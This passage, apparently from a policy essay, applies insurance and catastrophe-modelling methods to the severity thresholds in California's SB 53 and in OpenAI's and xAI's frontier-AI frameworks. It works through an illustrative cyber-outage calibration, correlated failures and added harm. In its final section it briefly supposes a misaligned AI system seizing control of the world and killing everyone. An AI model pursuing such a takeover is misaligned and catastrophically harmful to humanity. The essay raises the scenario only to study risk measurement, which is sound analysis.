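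If insurers had to pay the full $200 billion in OpenAI's older threshold, the payout would exceed what they pay for natural catastrophes in an average year and equal a quarter of reinsurers' capital.

Insurers would pay much less for a cyberattack. In Lloyd's 2017 cyber scenarios, insurance covered 7% to 13% of the loss. At that rate, a $200 billion attack would cost insurers $14 billion to $26 billion, although more companies have cover now. That is close to the lower estimates of the 200-year insured cyber loss, so cyber insurers may already plan for an economic loss of the size at which OpenAI's older framework begins.

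### Inflation, single incidents and small losses

| Rule | Rises with inflation | Defines one event | Losses spread over many small events |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | "Single incident", with no rule for combining losses | Count only if they form one incident |
| OpenAI (2026) | No | "Single incident", also undefined | As in SB 53 |
| OpenAI (2025) | No | No | Can count, but the harm must be immediate or beyond remedy |
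| xAI (August 2025) | No | No | Count only if they come from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure |

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes a $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks from an older federal risk assessment and raises it to about $1.4 billion for inflation. California's legislature chose $1 billion in 2025 without adjusting it for inflation, so its threshold was already almost 30% lower in real terms than the original federal one.

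A fixed dollar threshold also becomes equivalent to fewer deaths as the official value of preventing a death rises. That value was $9.1 million in 2012, so $1 billion was equivalent to 110 deaths then and to 70 in 2025. If the value keeps growing at the same rate, about 3.5% a year, it will reach $20 million around 2035. California's two thresholds will then be equivalent, and after that the dollar threshold will be easier to meet.

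From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this list doesn't include "catastrophic risk", the definition that contains the threshold. A draft bill in Congress, the US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

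The single-incident wording has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. They point out that SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together. The European Union's rules for banks and insurers do require firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

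When Gomez and colleagues combined related incidents in this way, a wave of sexual deepfakes met their criteria for a response, although each image alone scored too low. xAI's Grok had produced the images at up to 6,700 an hour.

They also object that SB 53 doesn't cover moderate harms, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. This seems to support a separate reporting rule more than a lower catastrophe threshold. Insurers model everyday claims and catastrophes separately for a similar reason. For ongoing harms, such as chatbots' effects on vulnerable users, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in their rate, as banks do with fraud.

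Small losses may make up most of the total. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated how much cybercrime would increase if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Using the same kind of multiplication as SaferAI's cyber models, they got about $68 billion a year in added harm. About 73% came from phishing, simple malware and other crimes by less skilled attackers, and no single crime of this kind causes close to $1 billion in harm. The researchers chose the inputs for illustration, and they say that small crimes dominate because of a modelling choice.

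Anterola and colleagues compare their annual total with California's $1 billion, though they acknowledge that the law's figure applies to one incident. By that comparison, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. Applying the figure to single incidents could give a completely different answer, because the $68 billion of harm from phishing includes no single catastrophe. A law that aims to limit both kinds of harm needs two thresholds, one for the largest event and one for the year's total.

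SB 53's definition also excludes some attacks because it limits which conduct by the model counts. A gang that directed a model through each step of a cyberattack could cause $5 billion of damage without meeting the definition, because the gang would be supervising and controlling the model. OpenAI's 2026 framework has no such limit and covers models that make attacks easier for people.

Other critics object to the law on broader grounds. *More on SB 53*, written for the newsletter Out of Control before the bill passed, accused it of a "fundamental mischaracterization of risk" and argued that the $500 million revenue cut-off for large developers has nothing to do with danger. A model doesn't become safer because a small company trained it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that requiring companies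 to disclose risks isn't enough. If so, a better severity threshold would improve the disclosures but wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

### An illustrative calibration for one cyber outage

The methods from insurance and safety regulation can produce a threshold for a single peril. In this example, attackers use an AI model to find and exploit a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, and those companies can't operate for several days. All losses from the flaw within 30 days count as one event. Severity is the economic loss in 2026 dollars, including lost business, whether or not insurers pay. The frequencies and the tolerance line below are invented for illustration.

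**Severity.** The example assumes that losses above $1 billion follow a Pareto tail. Johansmeyer's sixteen major cyber events, the largest of which cost $65 billion, provide a weak check on the exponent. An exponent of 0.7 would produce a largest loss of at least $65 billion in 53% of records like this one, compared with 18% for an exponent of 1 and 2% for 1.5. The lower exponents, which mean heavier tails, fit better, but the events are too few and too mixed to determine the exponent, so the example uses 1 and tests the other two.

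**Frequency.** Sixteen major cyber events in about 25 years is a rate of roughly 0.6 a year. The example assumes that AI adds 0.1 outages a year that cost at least $1 billion, which would raise that rate by about 16%. The low estimate of 0.02 outages a year would raise it by about 3%, and the high estimate of 0.5 by about 78%.

**Tolerance.** Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers state their tolerance for each type of risk as a probability and a severity. Suppose the public will accept AI-added outages of $10 billion or more at most once in 200 years. European insurance rules use the same probability, and private cover for AI might run out near that amount. Suppose also that the public wants outages ten times as costly to be a hundred times rarer, as on the Dutch line for industrial accidents. Outages costing *x* billion dollars or more would then be acceptable at most 0.5/*x*²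 times a year.

**Result.** If AI adds *λ* outages a year and the tail exponent is *a*, outages that cost at least *x* billion dollars happen *λ*/*x*^*a* times a year. This equals the permitted frequency at

*x* = (0.5/*λ*)^(1/(2 − *a*))

Above that size, AI adds outages more often than the public accepts, so this is the severity threshold.

| Outages added per year | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 |
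|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $12 billion | $25 billion | $625 billion |
| 0.1 | $3.4 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| 0.5 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The central threshold is $5 billion, five times California's figure and a fortieth of OpenAI's older one. Evidence could improve two of the inputs, frequency and the exponent, and frequency affects the threshold more. With an exponent of 1, the threshold varies 25-fold across the range of frequencies, from $1 billion to $25 billion. At the central frequency, it varies about sevenfold across the range of exponents. The two inputs also interact, so a low frequency combined with a light tail gives a threshold of $625 billion.

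The steepness of the tolerance line matters more than either. If the public wanted outages ten times as costly to be only ten times rarer, a line through the same $10 billion point would run parallel to the central loss curve. Adding 0.1 outages a year would then be intolerable at every size, and adding 0.02 would be tolerable at every size, so neither case would have a severity threshold. The steepness reflects a judgement about how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones, which cyber data cannot provide.

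The same formula gives how often AI would have to add such an outage to justify each existing threshold. With an exponent of 1, the rate is one every two years for California's $1 billion and one every 400 years for OpenAI's $200 billion. With an exponent of 1.5, the rate for $200 billion is one every 28 years, which is more plausible, but the sixteen past events fit such a light tail poorly.

A safety threshold could be set more simply at the loss for a fixed return period, as insurance regulators do for capital, but it would then rise as attacks became more common and exempt more and more of them. The 200-year loss, for example, is $20 billion in the central case but would be $100 billion if AI made the outages five times as frequent. Such a rise is appropriate for capital requirements, because an insurer should hold more capital as its risk grows.

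### Capabilities that change within months

Hurricane modellers can learn from a century of storms because hurricanes change slowly, but AI capabilities can change within months. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never completed the attack in ten attempts. Two models from April did, with GPT-5.5 succeeding in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. A frequency estimated in February would have been out of date by April, yet SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks only once a year.

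This objection applies mainly to the frequency estimate. A new AI model doesn't change how many beds a city's hospitals have or what a week without payments costs a retailer. A developer could keep the scenario, the unit of loss and the tolerance line, and re-estimate only the frequency before each major release.

The new estimate would still rest on very few tests. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%, so the tests can't clearly separate the two April models. The success rate also rises with the amount of computation the model may use. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix that amount and propose stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero.

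They apply the rule to the lower end of the confidence interval so that one lucky attempt won't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, it would take three successes in ten attempts to meet the rule.

### Attackers who adapt

If one developer blocks criminals, some will switch to a rival's model, or to one they can download and strip of its safeguards. Suppose 100 groups use a model to attack companies and new safeguards stop 80 of them, but 60 of the 80 find an equally useful model elsewhere. The developer would see misuse of its model fall by 80%, but the number of groups attacking companies would fall by only 20%.

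A developer can avoid part of this error by estimating the frequency for the whole peril, across all models, as the calibration above does. Moving between models then leaves the total unchanged. But regulators would still have to divide the permitted frequency among developers, and no developer can fully control its share.

Defenders adapt as well. Anterola and colleagues assume in their main estimate that AI doesn't help defenders, then test what happens if better defences prevent some of the added harm from less skilled attackers. With their inputs, preventing three-quarters of that harm would cut the total from $68 billion to $31 billion a year, and preventing all of it would leave $18 billion from skilled attackers. Because attackers and defenders both adapt, it makes sense to use a wide range of frequencies, though too wide a range makes the threshold unusable.

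### One model, many failures

Correlated failures make reinsurance more expensive, and they can also turn small losses into a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million through an AI failure. The total expected loss is $100 million a year, whether or not the failures are correlated. If they are independent, about ten companies suffer one in a typical year, and the chance that the total reaches California's $1 billion threshold is practically zero. If all 1,000 companies depend on the same model and fail together, there is a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion loss, which makes crossing the threshold a 100-year event.

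*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing AI subscriptions, describes a similar case. If a software company promises to cover its customers' losses, one fault in the underlying AI model can trigger claims on all its contracts at once. Actuaries have mathematical methods for handling such linked claims, but no loss records from AI catastrophes with which to calibrate them. The paper concludes that the only option is to calibrate with similar events, such as cloud outages, attacks through software suppliers and faulty model updates.

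Catastrophe models are designed to handle this kind of accumulation, so the objection is about missing data. A regulator could require business customers of the largest AI providers to estimate what they would lose if a named model failed for three days, then add up the answers. The total would give a severity without requiring a probability. Similar events would help to estimate how long outages last, but they may be a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because a company that has released a faulty update wants to fix it and an attacker does not.

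Geographic spread is harder to account for. Carpenter and colleagues note that the US Treasury's terrorism scenarios are local and don't spread, while many AI scenarios are global. If a bomb closes one city, nearby cities can send help. That help wouldn't be available if a failure happened everywhere at once, so losses estimated from local disasters may be too low.

### Total harm and added harm

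Developers argue, reasonably, that they should be held responsible only for the harm their models add, since criminals attacked companies long before AI could help them. In the calibration, the existing rate of major cyber events would produce losses above $10 billion about once in 16 years, far more often than the permitted once in 200. If the tolerance line applied to all cyberattacks, every model would fail, even one that added no harm.

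Severity and frequency therefore need different treatment. The size of the whole event determines whether it is a catastrophe, because an outage that closes a hospital does the same harm whatever share of it AI caused. Only the events that AI adds, or the increase it causes in the frequency of large ones, should count against the developer's limit.

The result then depends on what a developer compares its model with. Suppose attackers would cause 0.1 large outages a year without AI, and 0.2 if one or more of five equally capable models were available. If each developer compares its model with a world without AI, each reports that its model adds 0.1 outages a year. If each assumes that the other four models stay on the market, each reports that its model adds none, although the five models together have doubled the risk.

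Some existing rules guard against this. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the test is whether people could have caused the harm with tools from about 2021. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to a competitor's.

The added harm will rarely be visible in crime statistics. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their $68 billion addition is less than a tenth of that interval's width. So developers would have to estimate the addition directly, from tests and expert judgement, and outsiders would have little chance of checking it against actual losses.

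### What a cap leaves out

Some of the people most worried about AI fear human extinction, but insurance methods stop far short of disasters that large. The share of expected harm they omit depends on how heavy the tail of the distribution is. The table below assumes that AI disasters follow a Pareto tail from 1,000 deaths up to the world population of about 8.3 billion, and shows the share of expected deaths that come from disasters with more than 10 million deaths.

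| Tail exponent | Share of expected deaths from disasters that kill more than 10 million |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 1% |

An analysis that stopped at 10 million deaths would omit nearly all the expected harm if the tail had the exponent from past epidemics, but almost none if the tail were close to that of terrorist attacks. This calculation also assumes that the same curve continues to extinction. A misaligned AI system that took control of the world could kill everyone without a matching series of smaller disasters, so the true share of expected harm omitted could be high even if the tail of ordinary accidents is light.

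Losses measured in money have the same problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives scenarios for loss of control with losses from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the latter close to the total wealth of the world's households. A $550 trillion loss with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year would add $55 billion to the average annual loss, while a $30 billion loss with a 1 in 100 chance would add only $300 million. The total would therefore depend almost entirely on the probability chosen for the largest scenario, and no insurer has experience relevant to estimating that probability.

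The rest of the estimate is therefore meaningful only with a cap, which the analyst should state next to the result. A developer might find that its model adds a tolerable risk of $5 billion outages, but this would not be evidence about the risk of extinction. Some safeguards, such as securing a model against theft, probably reduce both risks, but not all do, so a developer that spent its whole safety budget on the disasters it could price might neglect extinction, which matters most.
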